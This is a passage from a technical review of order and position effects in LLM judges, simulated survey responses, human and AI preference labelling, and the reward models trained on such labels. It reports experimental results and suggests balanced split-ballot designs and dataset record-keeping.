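The second is to balance the orders even when the model has a position term. Liu and colleagues prove that leaving out a small position effect distorts the scores and sensitivities much less when the orders are balanced. Halving the position effect then cuts the distortion to about a quarter, whereas with unbalanced orders the distortion may only halve. The same argument applies to any part of the position effect that a constant β doesn't capture.

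In *Interpretable Feature Discovery from Unstructured Data Using LLMs and Statistical Choice Models*, Arnaudo, Bennouna and Martin (2026) had a language model judge which text was stronger on features such as work experience. They fitted a related model with one position effect for all features. Fitting a separate effect for each feature barely changed the scores, because they had randomized the order.

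### A corrected judge can still disagree with people

The position term improves predictions of an AI judge's verdicts much more than predictions of human votes. On MT-Bench, it lowered the log loss for new verdicts from the AI judges by 16%. When Liu and colleagues used the resulting scores to predict human votes, the loss fell by only 1.5%, from 0.5687 to 0.5604. This improvement is statistically significant but small, because the correction does not change a judge's other preferences.

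Cai and colleagues therefore handle agreement with people in a separate step. They first estimate the ranking that the judges share, after removing position effects, and then adjust it using a limited number of human votes. The method gives the human votes more weight when the judges' shared ranking predicts them poorly.

They also tested whether that shared ranking could explain human votes on non-English prompts, which made up 828 of the 7,738 Chatbot Arena records. With all the available votes, the test rejected the ranking in every random split where they could run it. When they estimated the ranking only from the judges' verdicts on non-English prompts, the test did not reject it in any split. Both tests included the position correction, so the mismatch came from using a ranking based mostly on English conversations.

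Human annotators may also disagree with each other. SummEval has labels from three experts and five crowdworkers, and Zhang and colleagues predicted each person's labels from everyone else's. Adding GPT-4o-mini's verdicts, corrected for position, raised accuracy from 43.7% to 65.3% for the experts but lowered it from 68.9% to 42.3% for the crowdworkers.

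## The order of score options, criteria and earlier items

Even when a judge scores one answer at a time, its scores can depend on the order of the score options, of the criteria or of the items it graded earlier.

### Choosing a score from a list

A typical rubric has five lines, from "Score 1" to "Score 5", each describing an answer that deserves that score. The judge picks the description that fits best, so scoring is a multiple-choice question. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, from February 2026, tests whether judges favour lines in certain positions, as people sometimes do with a printed survey card.

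This bias is harder to see than a preference between two slots. If a judge gives 40% of answers a 4, most of those answers may deserve a 4, or the judge may favour whichever score is listed fourth. To separate these explanations, the study uses ten orders that put every score in every place exactly twice. A judge that responds only to the descriptions will therefore choose each place 20% of the time, whatever scores the answers deserve.

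Six open-weight judges scored chatbot answers from MT-Bench and Vicuna-Bench, stories from the HANNA dataset, and news summaries from SummEval. That made 2,816 scoring tasks, each presented in ten orders. The first two columns of numbers below are for the summaries.

| Judge | Chose the first place | Chose the last place | Spread of place effects, all datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 11.5% | 31.4% | 0.72 |
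| Gemma-3-12B | 21.6% | 24.3% | 0.52 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 27.8% | 16.8% | 0.40 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 18.4% | 22.9% | 0.26 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 20.9% | 23.7% | 0.23 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 20.3% | 21.1% | 0.15 |

The last column comes from a model in which each position adds a fixed amount to the log-odds of the score shown there. The spread is the standard deviation of those amounts. If a judge would otherwise be evenly split between a 3 and a 4, and the 4's position adds 0.72 more than the 3's, the judge picks the 4 about 67% of the time.

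Gemma-3-27B favoured the last position on all four datasets and GPT-OSS-20B favoured the first, so the direction of the bias depends on the judge. Changing the number of score options didn't remove the bias, but for five of the six judges it was weakest with three or five options and stronger with two or nine.

Changes to the prompt didn't remove the order effect either. Telling the judge to ignore the order of the options left the average spread almost unchanged, and writing the rubric as running prose increased it by 21%. The best prompt tested cut the spread by a third by giving the judge worked reference points for both ends of the scale.

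### What rotating the options improves

To see whether rotation makes scores more accurate, the researchers averaged ten scores per item over the balanced orders, over ten random orders, and over ten repeats of the usual order. They compared these averages with human ratings of the stories and summaries for 12 combinations of judge and dataset. In eight of the 12, balanced orders raised the correlation with human ratings by 0.02 to 0.08 compared with repeating the usual order, and they never did detectably worse. Random orders did about as well as balanced ones. Averaging over three balanced orders gave 70% of the gain from ten, and averaging over five gave 87%.

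The researchers conclude that rotation helps only judges with a strong bias, but their results only loosely support this. Qwen3.5-27B has a fairly mild bias and gained 0.076 on the stories, while Gemma-3-12B has a stronger one and gained nothing there. Some of the gain may come from finer scores, which can separate answers that would otherwise tie. At temperature zero, ten repeats in one order give nearly the same whole number each time, whereas the scores from ten different orders can average 3.4 or 3.7.

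When the researchers ranked four answers to each prompt, switching from the fixed order to balanced orders changed the top answer on 15–41% of prompts. Even GPT-OSS-120B, which hardly favours any position, changed its top answer on 21–38%. Ties may also explain part of this, because if two answers both get a 4 in the fixed order, the choice between them is already arbitrary.

As in pairwise judging, differences in quality still look too small after the order is balanced. Suppose a judge follows the rubric 80% of the time and picks whichever score is listed last the other 20%. If the scale runs from 1 to 5, an answer that deserves a 4 averages 0.8 × 4 + 0.2 × 5 = 4.2, and one that deserves a 2 averages 2.6. Over balanced orders, each score is listed last equally often, so the averages become 3.8 and 2.2. These are centred on the middle of the scale, but the gap between them is still 1.6 instead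 of 2. If the judge always picked the last score listed, every answer would average 3 over balanced orders.

### Models that answer questionnaires

In *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) gave 43 language models 25 questions from the US Census Bureau's American Community Survey. Every model had a substantial bias involving the option labelled "A". The researchers then averaged each model's answers over all the orders of the options, or over a large sample of orders when there were too many.

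After averaging removed the order effect, models without instruction training split their answers almost evenly on every question. Most people answer "no" when asked whether they have given birth in the past year, but these models were about as divided on that question as on any other. This also explained an earlier puzzle about whose views the models represent, since they seemed closest to whichever groups had the most evenly divided answers.

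Larger models give more stable answers than smaller ones when they write out their choice. Ahnert, Haensch and colleagues (2025), in *Survey Response Generation*, had ten open-weight models simulate voters and other survey respondents. They showed the options in the original or reversed order, with and without letters, and measured agreement across the four versions, where 1 is perfect. For models with 32 to 70 billion parameters, agreement was 0.74 when the model had to write out one of the options, but 0.27 when the researchers read the probabilities of its first word. The smallest models reached only 0.18 when they wrote out an option. These figures combine the effects of order and labels.

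Williams, Weeber and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Marginal Distributions*, had Phi-3-mini, a small model, answer 193 questions from the World Values Survey as a member of various groups, such as Germans or conservatives. They reversed the answer scale for a random half of their samples. On a common scale from 0 to 1, the average answer was about 0.47 with the original order and 0.26 with the reversed one. This shift of about 0.2, or 0.8 points on a five-point scale, favoured the options listed later. Versions of the model trained on posts by members of each group shifted by 0.13 to 0.30.

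Williams and colleagues kept the half-and-half split as their correction, so their averages aren't biased toward either end of the scale. But combining two halves with different averages makes the simulated population look more varied than it is, and diversity of opinion was one of the things the study set out to measure. A gap of 0.21 between the halves adds about 0.105² = 0.011 to the variance of the answers. The total variance was about 0.075, so roughly a seventh of the apparent diversity came from the direction of the scale.

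### Several criteria in one prompt

Scoring several criteria in one call can produce a question-order effect. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) includes one template that gives the judge a single criterion per call and another that lists all the criteria and requires verdicts in the same order.

*Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* also tested the order of criteria. The same six judges scored stories on six criteria and summaries on four, in balanced orders. A criterion's position significantly changed its score in 58 of 60 combinations of judge and criterion. The average gap between a criterion's highest- and lowest-scoring positions was 0.2 to 0.5 points on a five-point scale, depending on the judge and dataset, and the largest single gap was 0.80. For example, Qwen3.5-9B's ratings of how engaging the stories were came out 0.52 points above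 its average when that criterion was first and 0.25 below when it was fourth.

Balancing the order of criteria detectably improved agreement with people in 6 of 12 combinations, by 0.02 to 0.09. Random orders again did about as well.

Like other cyclic rotations, this design doesn't balance neighbours. Each criterion only follows the same two others, so the researchers can't fully separate the effect of its position from the effect of the criteria before it.

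Putting several criteria in one prompt can also change the verdicts in ways that reordering the criteria can't remove. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared judging each criterion in a separate call with judging the whole rubric in one call. Two AI judges gave true-or-false verdicts on medical and scientific answers, and the researchers measured accuracy against the majority vote of three stronger models. Judging the whole rubric in one call lowered accuracy in seven of eight settings.

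The smaller judge, Qwen2.5-3B, became more lenient at every position in the rubric, especially the early and middle ones. GPT-OSS-20B changed much less. Each criterion stays in the same position throughout the comparison, so some of the pattern could reflect which kinds of criteria tend to come last.

Another problem is halo, in which a general impression of a text influences all of its sub-scores. *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) measured halo on Brazilian practice exam essays scored on five criteria. It used the correlation between sub-scores that remains after a statistical model accounts for essay quality and judge severity. Scoring each criterion in a separate call cut the median correlation from 0.31 to 0.16 and reduced halo in five of six judges. The test was exploratory, and some halo remained, perhaps because each call still contained the whole essay.

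### Earlier questions and earlier items

Simulated survey respondents often answer a whole questionnaire in one call. In *Distributional Validity of a Korean Synthetic Persona Panel*, Kim and Cho (2026) tested how question order affects the answers in that setting. In September 2026 they had Gemini 3.5 Flash answer 36 questions as each of 1,141 invented Koreans. Each persona answered the questions three times in the same fixed order and once in its own random order.

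On individual questions, up to 32% of personas changed their answer under random order, compared with up to 14% between two fixed-order passes. These maximums may come from different questions, so the gap between them may not hold for any one question. The share who said they watched short-form videos rose from 33.4% to 60.1% under random order. No two fixed-order passes differed by more than 2.8 points on any of the eight main questions about service use. Kim and Cho suspect that the 33.4% figure is low partly because the question usually comes straight after questions about streaming and YouTube.

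Random order didn't consistently bring the answers closer to those of real Koreans. The estimate for watching short-form videos moved closer to the national survey's figure of 69.8% for the comparable group. But the simulated figure for having used generative AI rose from 41.1% to 46.9%, although only 13.8% of people had used it. The average error over all eight questions fell only from 16.8 to 14.8 points.

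Grading many people's work in one conversation creates the same kind of carry-over. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Impacts of Histories and Models on LLM Grading*, had Grok 4.1 Fast grade 50 reports by graduate students. It graded all the reports in alphabetical order in one conversation, all of them in reverse order in another, and each one separately in a fresh session. The researchers ran each version three times and averaged the grades.

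They measured how well two sets of grades agreed on the relative standing of the students, with 1 meaning perfect agreement. Grades from the two long conversations agreed with each other at only 0.53, and with grades from the fresh sessions at 0.37 and 0.51. In a separate test on 180 reports, grades from single runs in fresh sessions agreed with each other at 0.67 or better. Averages of three runs should agree more closely than single runs, so random variation between runs is unlikely to explain the lower figures.

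Whether fresh sessions give *better* grades is less clear. In fresh sessions, 42% of the reports that teaching assistants had graded low fell in the bottom fifth, compared with 33% and 25% in the long conversations. Those percentages match 5, 4 and 3 reports out of 12, too few to rule out chance.

### When separate calls are enough

Giving each criterion or item its own call removes carry-over, because the earlier verdicts aren't in the new prompt. The order of the score options can still matter, so it also needs to be rotated or randomized across calls.

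A fresh call also doesn't help if the software copies old verdicts into it. This can happen when a system sends a rejected answer back for revision and then to the judge again. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 20 texts that never changed. In one version, the prompt included a note that the text was a revision, along with a score it had supposedly received earlier. That score was a random number below 4, the pass mark on the paper's scale of 0 to 5.

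The note lowered the average score in seven of eight judges, by 0.41 points for GPT-4.1 and 0.71 for Claude 4.5 Sonnet. Claude's acceptance rate fell by 22 percentage points. A warning to disregard the note didn't reduce the total effect. The judges had no information showing that the number was random, and a real earlier score can be useful evidence. But the second score then partly depends on the first, so a developer can't count it as an independent check.

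The main drawback of separate calls is cost. *Autorubric* (2026), a grading framework, makes one call for every combination of judge and criterion. With three judges and five criteria, that is 15 calls per answer instead of three, and each call must include the whole answer.

Sometimes the items have to share a context. One criterion may refer to the verdict on another, or a researcher may want a simulated respondent's answers to be consistent with each other. A developer may also plan to use a single call in practice and need to know how that version behaves. In these cases, a split ballot can measure the order effect without adding calls to an ordinary grading run.

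### A split ballot for five criteria

Suppose a developer wants to grade 1,000 answers on criteria A to E, with one call per answer. Five criteria have 120 possible orders, but ten are enough to balance both places and neighbours:

| Group | Order | Group | Order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A B E C D | 6 | D C E B A |
| 2 | B C A D E | 7 | E D A C B |
| 3 | C D B E A | 8 | A E B D C |
| 4 | D E C A B | 9 | B A C E D |
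| 5 | E A D B C | 10 | C B D A E |

Groups 6 to 10 use the criterion orders of groups 1 to 5 in reverse. Across the ten groups, each criterion appears twice in every position and directly follows every other criterion twice. The developer randomly assigns 100 answers to each group and keeps the judge, the instructions and the order of the score options the same for all groups.

The developer mainly compares each criterion's average score across places in the list. For example, criterion A comes first in groups 1 and 8 and last in groups 3 and 6, which gives two sets of 200 answers to compare. If scores have a standard deviation of 1 point, the margin of error for the difference is about 0.2 points either way. This is small enough to detect the largest shifts in *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* but not the smallest. Five criteria and five places allow many comparisons, so the developer should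 choose the important ones in advance or use one overall test per criterion.

The same data can show whether the criterion directly before A matters. A directly follows B in groups 6 and 9, and E in groups 3 and 5. Each pair of groups has A once in second place and once in last, so a difference between the pairs can't come from A's place. It could still come partly from the criteria before B or E.

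None of these comparisons can detect an effect that is equally strong in every order, such as a general increase in leniency. To detect one, the developer can take 20 answers from each group, 200 in total, and score each criterion again in its own call, which adds 1,000 calls. Comparing these scores with the original ones shows how scoring the criteria together in one prompt changes the results.

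If the 1,000 answers come from two competing systems, each system needs 50 answers in every group, and the judge should see the criteria in the same order for both systems' answers to the same question. Otherwise the order could favour one system.

When a judge grades many items in one long conversation, each item can affect all the later ones, so 50 reports in one conversation don't count as 50 independent tests of order. The developer has to run several conversations, each with its own random order, and compare results between conversations. Zhou and colleagues used only one order and its reverse, which tied each report's place to its file name.

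## Order effects in preference labels from people and AI models

When a developer saves a judgment as training data, any order effect in it becomes part of the data. People and AI models both supply preference labels, and both can prefer a response because of its position.

### A lean towards the second response

*HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) describes a public dataset from Nvidia in which three to five people labeled most pairs of responses. Each annotator rated both responses on five-point scales for qualities such as helpfulness, then chose between them on a scale from "Response 1 is much better" to "Response 2 is much better". Annotators could reject both responses but couldn't declare a tie. The researchers averaged the three most similar choices and rounded the result, so a task could still end in a tie when annotators disagreed.

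Response 2 won 41.6% of the tasks and Response 1 won 36.5%. With about 9,100 tasks, the margin of error on the 5.1-point difference is about 1.8 points, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it. Wang and colleagues suggest that stronger models may have written more of the second responses, or that annotators may have favoured the response they read last.

It is unclear from the data whether Response 2's lead comes from position bias or a difference in quality. Tasks in which one response was only "slightly better" account for 3.7 of the 5.1 points, although they make up 43% of the tasks with a winner. Position bias would show up mainly in these close calls, but so would a small difference in quality if slightly stronger models filled the second slot. Response 2 also got the higher helpfulness rating in 39.3% of tasks, compared with 33.9% for Response 1. This may reflect a real difference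 in quality, but annotators rated both responses within the same task, so reading order could have affected these ratings too.

The labelling software could have answered the question by randomizing the order of each pair and recording it. Stronger models would then have appeared in each slot about equally often, so a lean of 5.1 points would almost certainly have come from order. The software could also have randomized the order separately for each annotator. Most pairs would then have been small split-ballot experiments, and comparing annotators who saw the same pair in different orders would have cancelled any difference in quality.

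Wang and colleagues consider the lean too small to do much harm, and contrast it with position bias of 25% to 75% in the LLM judges of 2023. The comparison is rough, because even if order caused the whole lean, 5.1% would only be the minimum share of tasks in which the choice depended on order. In some training runs the researchers added a copy of each pair with the responses and the label swapped. This balances the positions but doesn't correct the labels. If an annotator chose the worse response because it came second, both copies label that response as the preferred one.

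### Which question comes first

A labelling task can also have a question-order effect. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2022) tested this with hate speech on Twitter in *Improving Labeling Through Social Science Insights*. According to slides on the experiment (Eckman, Beck and colleagues, 2022, *Improving Label Collection Through Social Science Insights*), 1,007 annotators each labelled 20 tweets. Some chose between "hate speech", "offensive language" and "neither" on one screen. Others answered separate questions about hate speech and offensive language, in one order or the other.

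The first two columns of numbers below are the shares that *Annotation Sensitivity* (Kern, Eckman and colleagues, 2023) reports for this experiment. The last column is their sum.

| Version | Hate speech | Offensive only | Either |
|---|---|---|---|
| One screen | 41.3% | 40.0% | 81.3% |
| Hate speech first | 46.6% | 35.4% | 82.0% |
| Offensive language first | 39.3% | 33.8% | 73.1% |

The share of tweets that annotators labeled as hate speech was 7.3 percentage points higher when the hate speech question came first. But the two versions also differed in which answer led to a second question. Annotators asked about hate speech first saw the offensive language question only if they answered "no", while those asked about offensive language first saw the hate speech question only if they answered "yes". They could therefore avoid the second question by answering "yes" to hate speech in one version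 or "no" to offensive language in the other.

Survey researchers have seen respondents learn which answers spare them further questions and then choose those answers, a behavior called motivated misreporting. It would produce both main differences in the table, with more tweets labeled hate speech when "yes" ended the task and fewer tweets flagged as either kind when "no" ended it. The 7.3 points therefore combine the effects of the order and the skip rule.

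The order of the tweets seemed to matter even more. Annotators labelled a group of middling tweets as hate speech 51% of the time when they followed less hateful tweets, but 33% of the time when they followed more hateful ones. This 18-point difference is a contrast effect. The slides present the results as preliminary.

### From the labelling screen to the trained model

Kern and colleagues ran a cleaner experiment and also examined models trained on the labels. They assigned 917 annotators at random to five designs and collected three labels for each of 3,000 tweets in every design. Annotators considered both categories for every tweet, so no answer let them skip a question.

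The researchers then trained BERT, a small language model often used to classify text, on the labels from each design. They tested the models against labels from all five designs. The last two columns show the models' balanced accuracy, which is the average of their accuracy on flagged tweets and on unflagged tweets.

| Design | Labelled offensive | Labelled hateful | Accuracy, offensive | Accuracy, hateful |
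|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both on one screen | 51.6% | 26.8% | 77.2% | 69.0% |
| Two screens per tweet, hate speech first | 58.8% | 29.6% | 79.2% | 70.4% |
| Two screens per tweet, offensive first | 58.5% | 28.2% | 80.2% | 68.1% |
| All tweets for hate speech, then all for offensive | 54.4% | 33.5% | 79.7% | 70.1% |
| All tweets for offensive, then all for hate speech | 59.0% | 31.8% | 79.4% | 69.6% |

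Moving hate speech to the second screen lowered its share by 1.4 points, compared with 7.3 in the earlier experiment. This suggests the skip rule caused much of the earlier difference, though the experiments also differed in other ways. Kern and colleagues report the 1.4 points as clearly significant, but the difference is only about two standard errors in a plain comparison of two groups of about 9,000 labels.

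Order mattered more when annotators answered one question for all their tweets before starting on the other. They labeled 59.0% of tweets as offensive language when that question came in the first round, and 54.4% when it came in the second. Fatigue is one possible reason, since annotators had judged up to 50 tweets before the second round.

The effects on the models were modest. Models were least accurate on hate speech when annotators had judged it second for each tweet, scoring 2.3 points lower than with the reverse order, but there was no similar drop for offensive language. Models also did no better on test labels collected with the same design as their training labels than on labels from the other designs. They might have done better if they had learned quirks specific to their own design.

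The models' predictions agreed with each other more than the labels did. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, the majority hate speech labels from any two designs agreed at 0.48 to 0.60, while the models' predictions agreed at 0.75 to 0.84. Training seems to have reduced some of the differences between designs. Nobody knows which design gave the right labels, so the accuracy figures only measure agreement with other annotators.

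### Treating labelling as a survey

Eckman, Plank and Kreuter (2024) argue in *Position: Insights from Survey Methodology can Improve Training Data* that collecting labels is much like running a survey. A labeller has to understand the question, gather the relevant information, form a judgment and fit it to the available options, and can make a mistake or take a shortcut at any step. Opinion questions are especially sensitive to context, and "which response is more helpful?" is closer to an opinion question than to a factual one such as "is there a bicycle in this photo?"

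They recommend testing the instructions on a small group first, showing the items in random order, and keeping process data such as the time spent on each screen. They also want developers to publish the wording, the instructions and information about the labellers, as many American polling firms have agreed to do since 2014.

Eckman and colleagues don't present random order as a cure. They note that it can't be combined with active learning, in which an algorithm picks the items that would improve the model most. If the algorithm picks several very hateful posts in a row, labellers may judge the next post too mildly, and the algorithm will then use that label to choose more items.

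Evidence that earlier items affect later labels comes from several kinds of task. *Sequence Effects in Crowdsourced Annotations* (Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn) found such effects in three datasets, and the preceding item could shift a label in either direction. *Improving Annotation Quality* (Beck, 2025) summarizes a follow-up to the hate speech experiment, in which annotators became less likely to flag a tweet as the task went on. The trend was significant but small, and Eckman and colleagues note that the design couldn't identify its cause.

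In *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025), annotators scored how subjective texts were, and one noticed that they gave lower scores after a run of highly subjective texts. Each annotator saw the texts in a different random order, so no text was always at a disadvantage, but the researchers think the different orders caused some of the disagreement between annotators.

Beck also tested how people check labels that supposedly come from an AI model. Participants were less likely to correct a wrong value if flagging it meant entering the right one, which resembles the motivated misreporting found in surveys. In *Human-Centered Data Collection for Machine Learning*, a May 2026 course for survey researchers, Eckman, Gordon and Kreuter still recommended randomizing the order of items and documenting the task.

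These studies concern the questions asked about an item or the items shown before it. They don't measure how strongly people favour one slot when comparing two chatbot responses, the question HelpSteer2-Preference left open.

### Labels without a preference behind them

Some labels may not reflect a real preference. In *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that people often answer without having an opinion, or make one up on the spot from whatever the screen brings to mind. They are concerned with contested judgments, such as whether a reply is harmful or politically neutral, and accept that people usually have real preferences when one response is clearly better.

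They sort labels into four types. A "non-attitude" has no preference behind it. A "constructed preference" is one that the annotator forms during the task, so it may change with the context. A "measurement artifact" comes from a fault in the task or a misunderstanding of it, and a "genuine preference" is a real attitude. To tell these apart, they propose four checks, each of which needs something from the dataset:

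| Check | What the dataset needs | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Same item at different times | Repeated items across sessions | Non-attitudes |
| Same meaning in different words | Reworded versions of an item | Constructed preferences |
| Different order | Randomized presentation | Satisficing |
| Same understanding of the criteria | Annotator data and several items per concept | People using one word for different things |

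Ghafouri and colleagues applied the first two checks to existing data. In PRISM, a dataset of people's ratings of chatbot replies, they found 44 cases in which someone rated identical exchanges at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. They classed 25 of these as non-attitudes. One annotator rated a chatbot's reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. But they selected the 44 cases for being inconsistent, so the cases don't show how common non-attitudes are among all labels.

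In the second dataset, PluriHarms, people rated how harmful prompts were. Differently worded prompts with the same meaning got ratings more than 30 points apart in 16.7% of comparisons. The less consistent half of the annotators rated prompts 13 points less harmful on average. Removing highly inconsistent annotators changed the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts.

That figure shows how much the verdicts depend on whose labels count, but it is weaker evidence that the original verdicts were wrong, because removing annotators at random would also flip some close majorities. The link between inconsistency and leniency may be partly arithmetical, since someone who rates almost every prompt near 100 has little room to differ by 15 points. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering out these annotators would produce better reward models.

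Neither experiment varied the order, so they don't show how many preference labels depend on it. An order effect also wouldn't prove that the labeler has no preference. In the survey experiments on abortion, question order changed people's answers even though many people hold firm views on the subject.

### Are noisy labels good enough in bulk?

A reward model learns from thousands of labels, so no single label has to be reliable if errors are equally likely to favour either answer and therefore average out. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026), a paper on annotators working under stress, distinguishes independent shifts around a stable preference, which fade as the dataset grows, from a persistent shift in one direction, which does not. An order effect averages out if the order of the answers is randomised, but persists if one model's answers always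 come first.

Ghafouri and colleagues also consider the reply that statistical models can handle structured errors, for example by giving each annotator their own parameters. This can correct a bias towards one position if the data include the order in which the options were shown, but it can't recover a preference that the annotator never had.

### Labels from AI models

Early AI labellers had large order effects. In *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2024, first released in 2023), Lee, Phatale and colleagues had Google's PaLM 2 models choose between two summaries of a Reddit post. They showed each pair in both orders and counted how often the model chose the same position both times.

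| Labeller | Same slot in both orders | Slot favoured in those cases |
|---|---|---|
| PaLM 2 L (large) | 18% | First, in 94% |
| PaLM 2 S (small) | 21% | Second, in 91% |
| PaLM 2 XS (extra small) | 56% | Second, in 99% |

The best LLM judges of 2026 do much better on ordinary chat answers, but combining labels from models with opposite order biases can hide those biases in a dataset. If a developer labelled half of the pairs with PaLM 2 L and half with PaLM 2 S, their biases would almost cancel. The second answer would be chosen more often than the first by less than one percentage point, although about a fifth of the choices depended on order. An analyst could find the problem only if the dataset recorded which model had labelled each pair.

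For training, Lee and colleagues averaged the probabilities from the two orders and kept the average as a graded label, such as 0.6 for one summary and 0.4 for the other, instead of picking a winner. Averaging removes the net lean toward one position, but it also hides how much each label depended on order. A label of 0.6 could come from 0.6 in both orders, or from 0.95 in one and 0.25 in the other, and nobody can tell these cases apart from a dataset that keeps only the average.

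The study also gives some support to the argument from bulk. Reward models trained on the AI labels matched people's preferences less often than those trained on human labels (74.2% against 79.3% for summaries), yet people liked the resulting summaries equally well. But averaging over both orders had already balanced the two positions in the AI labels, so the result doesn't show that a systematic bias toward one position is harmless.

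### What preference datasets usually keep

Preference datasets usually record a prompt, a preferred response and a rejected one, but not the order in which the responses were shown. Wang and colleagues could detect a lean toward one position in HelpSteer2-Preference only because their scale referred to "Response 1" and "Response 2".

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk wrote in September 2026 that datasets available for analysis typically contain the prompt, the responses and the choice, and often the time. They don't reliably identify the annotator. They usually lack the annotator's earlier items, time on task and breaks, so nobody can check for contrast effects or fatigue. Ghafouri and colleagues chose PRISM and PluriHarms partly because the more widely used datasets rarely include repeat ratings of the same response by the same person.

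Developers who collected AI preferences in 2026 handled order in different ways. Raychev and colleagues asked for a verdict on each pair in both orders and discarded the pairs whose verdicts flipped. Sana and colleagues drew a new random order for each of five rankings. Either method can limit order effects, but later users can measure what remains only if the dataset keeps each verdict and the order in which the answers were shown. Liu and colleagues found that some datasets erase this information by relabelling every preferred answer as "A".

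### What a dataset needs to record

The record has to describe each judgment separately, before anyone averages or filters the results.

| Record | What it makes possible |
|---|---|
| The slot and label of each response | Detecting a lean towards a slot or a letter |
| The rule that set the order, and whether it applied per pair or per annotator | Telling position bias from uneven placement |
| The model that wrote each response | Checking the balance of the slots, or fitting a position term |
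| The annotator, or the AI labeller's version, prompt and settings | Separating labellers that lean in opposite directions |
| The raw choice, including ties and rejections | Seeing disagreement that averaging would hide |
| The time, the place in the session and the items before it | Detecting contrast effects and fatigue |
| The order of the questions and answer options | Comparing versions of the task |

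Wang and colleagues left out the 22% of tasks whose average choice rounded to zero, because such labels give a reward model little information. But if annotators see a pair in different orders, order effects can make them disagree and bring the average close to zero. Dropping the disputed pairs would then hide much of the effect, so the developer should publish them too, marked as excluded from training.

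Randomizing the order of the responses and keeping a full record is enough to estimate the net lean toward one position, but detecting a lean as small as the one in HelpSteer2-Preference takes at least about 1,600 independent judgments.

Finding the labels that depend on order also requires repeating some comparisons. For an AI labeller, the developer can run the swapped-order experiment on a random sample of pairs. With people, the developer can use a split ballot on each pair, or bring the same people back after a delay and show some of them the original order again and the rest the reversed order.

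## What order does to reward models and the models trained on them

An order effect in preference labels can affect a reward model in two ways. If the order of the answers was random, the labels are noisier and the differences in reward between answers are too small. If the order was correlated with a feature of the answers, such as which model wrote them, the reward model learns to favour that feature.

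### When the order is random

A reward model trained on labels from randomly ordered comparisons learns the weakened preferences. For example, if the judge's position effect β is 1, the reward model learns a quality gap of 0.4 as 0.316.

Smaller rewards often do no harm in themselves. Many trainers use group relative policy optimization (GRPO), in which the policy writes several answers to a prompt and the algorithm compares each reward with the others:

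advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

With some training methods, rewards of 1, 2 and 3 produce the same advantages as rewards of 0.8, 1.6 and 2.4, so shrinking all rewards by the same proportion has no effect. Other methods weigh the raw reward against a penalty for moving too far from the starting model. Shrinking the rewards then has the same effect as increasing the penalty, so the trainer has to adjust the penalty.

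The noise is a bigger problem, because a developer needs about 1.6 times as many labels from this judge as from an unbiased one to estimate a small quality gap with the same precision. With a judge that picks the first of two equal answers 90% of the time, the developer needs 7.7 times as many. Much of this increase can be avoided if the dataset records the order. If the developer also knows β and adds it to the reward model's loss as a position term, the figures fall to 1.3 and 2.8, because a verdict against the favoured slot then counts for more than a verdict for it.

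### When the order goes with the source

Suppose a developer collects labels on answers from two equally good models, P and Q, and the software shows P's answer first in 80% of pairs. A judge with a β of 1 picks the first of two equal answers 73.1% of the time and the second 26.9% of the time. P's share of the labels is then:

0.8 × 73.1% + 0.2 × 26.9% = 63.9%

The log-odds of 63.9% are 0.57, so a reward model that can tell P's answers from Q's lowers its penalty by scoring P's answers 0.57 higher. Collecting more labels on the same schedule only makes that estimate more precise. Q would have to be good enough to win 66% of unbiased comparisons to tie with P in these labels.

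A scalar reward model doesn't receive the name of the model that wrote an answer, but writing style can reveal it. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) measured how typical each of 4,800 answers from 24 language models was of one particular model compared with a panel of others, then correlated this measure with scores from five reward models. The correlations averaged about 0.1 in absolute value, but reached 0.2 to 0.4, positive or negative, for individual language models. Reward models can therefore learn a preference for a source. The study doesn't connect these preferences to the order of answers in the training labels, and they could have other causes, such as which models wrote most of the training data.

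The same thing can happen with any feature that correlates with an answer's position. If the software lists answers in the order they finish generating, short answers will tend to come first, and a judge that favours the first slot will produce labels that reward brevity.

In the example with P and Q, a position term can still repair the damage, because each model's answers appear in both slots.

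### Scalar reward models and the order of options

A scalar reward model can't favour a slot, but the order of items within the text it scores can still affect the score. Fein and colleagues tested this with multiple-choice questions in which the prompt listed four options and the answer named one. They moved the correct option through all four positions and recorded how often each reward model got the question right.

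The table gives the spread (standard deviation) of a model's accuracy across the four positions, in percentage points, before and after a correction. A model unaffected by the order would have a spread close to zero.

| Reward model | Mathematics, before | After | General knowledge, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 27.7 | 4.3 | 15.0 | 7.7 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 17.2 | 16.0 | 1.4 | 1.5 |
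| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 10.8 | 7.9 | 5.3 | 4.2 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 7.8 | 6.4 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 7.6 | 7.7 | 0.8 | 0.9 |

Four of the five models did better when the correct option came first than when it came last. DeBERTa, an older model, did best when the correct option came last. The format of the prompt also mattered. When the prompt listed the options in a sentence, Skywork-Llama-8B's accuracy on mathematics differed by 24 points depending on whether the correct option came first or last, even though the model led a major reward model leaderboard at the time.

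Biased labels can't be the whole explanation. The three Skywork models share a training pipeline but are built on different language models, and their spreads on mathematics range from 7.6 to 17.2.

The correction works on the model's activations just before it computes the reward. For each position, the researchers averaged the activations for answers that chose the option there, subtracted the average for answers that chose an option elsewhere, and scaled the result to length 1. This gives a direction p that stands for the position. They then removed that direction from every activation vector h:

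corrected h = h − (p · h) p

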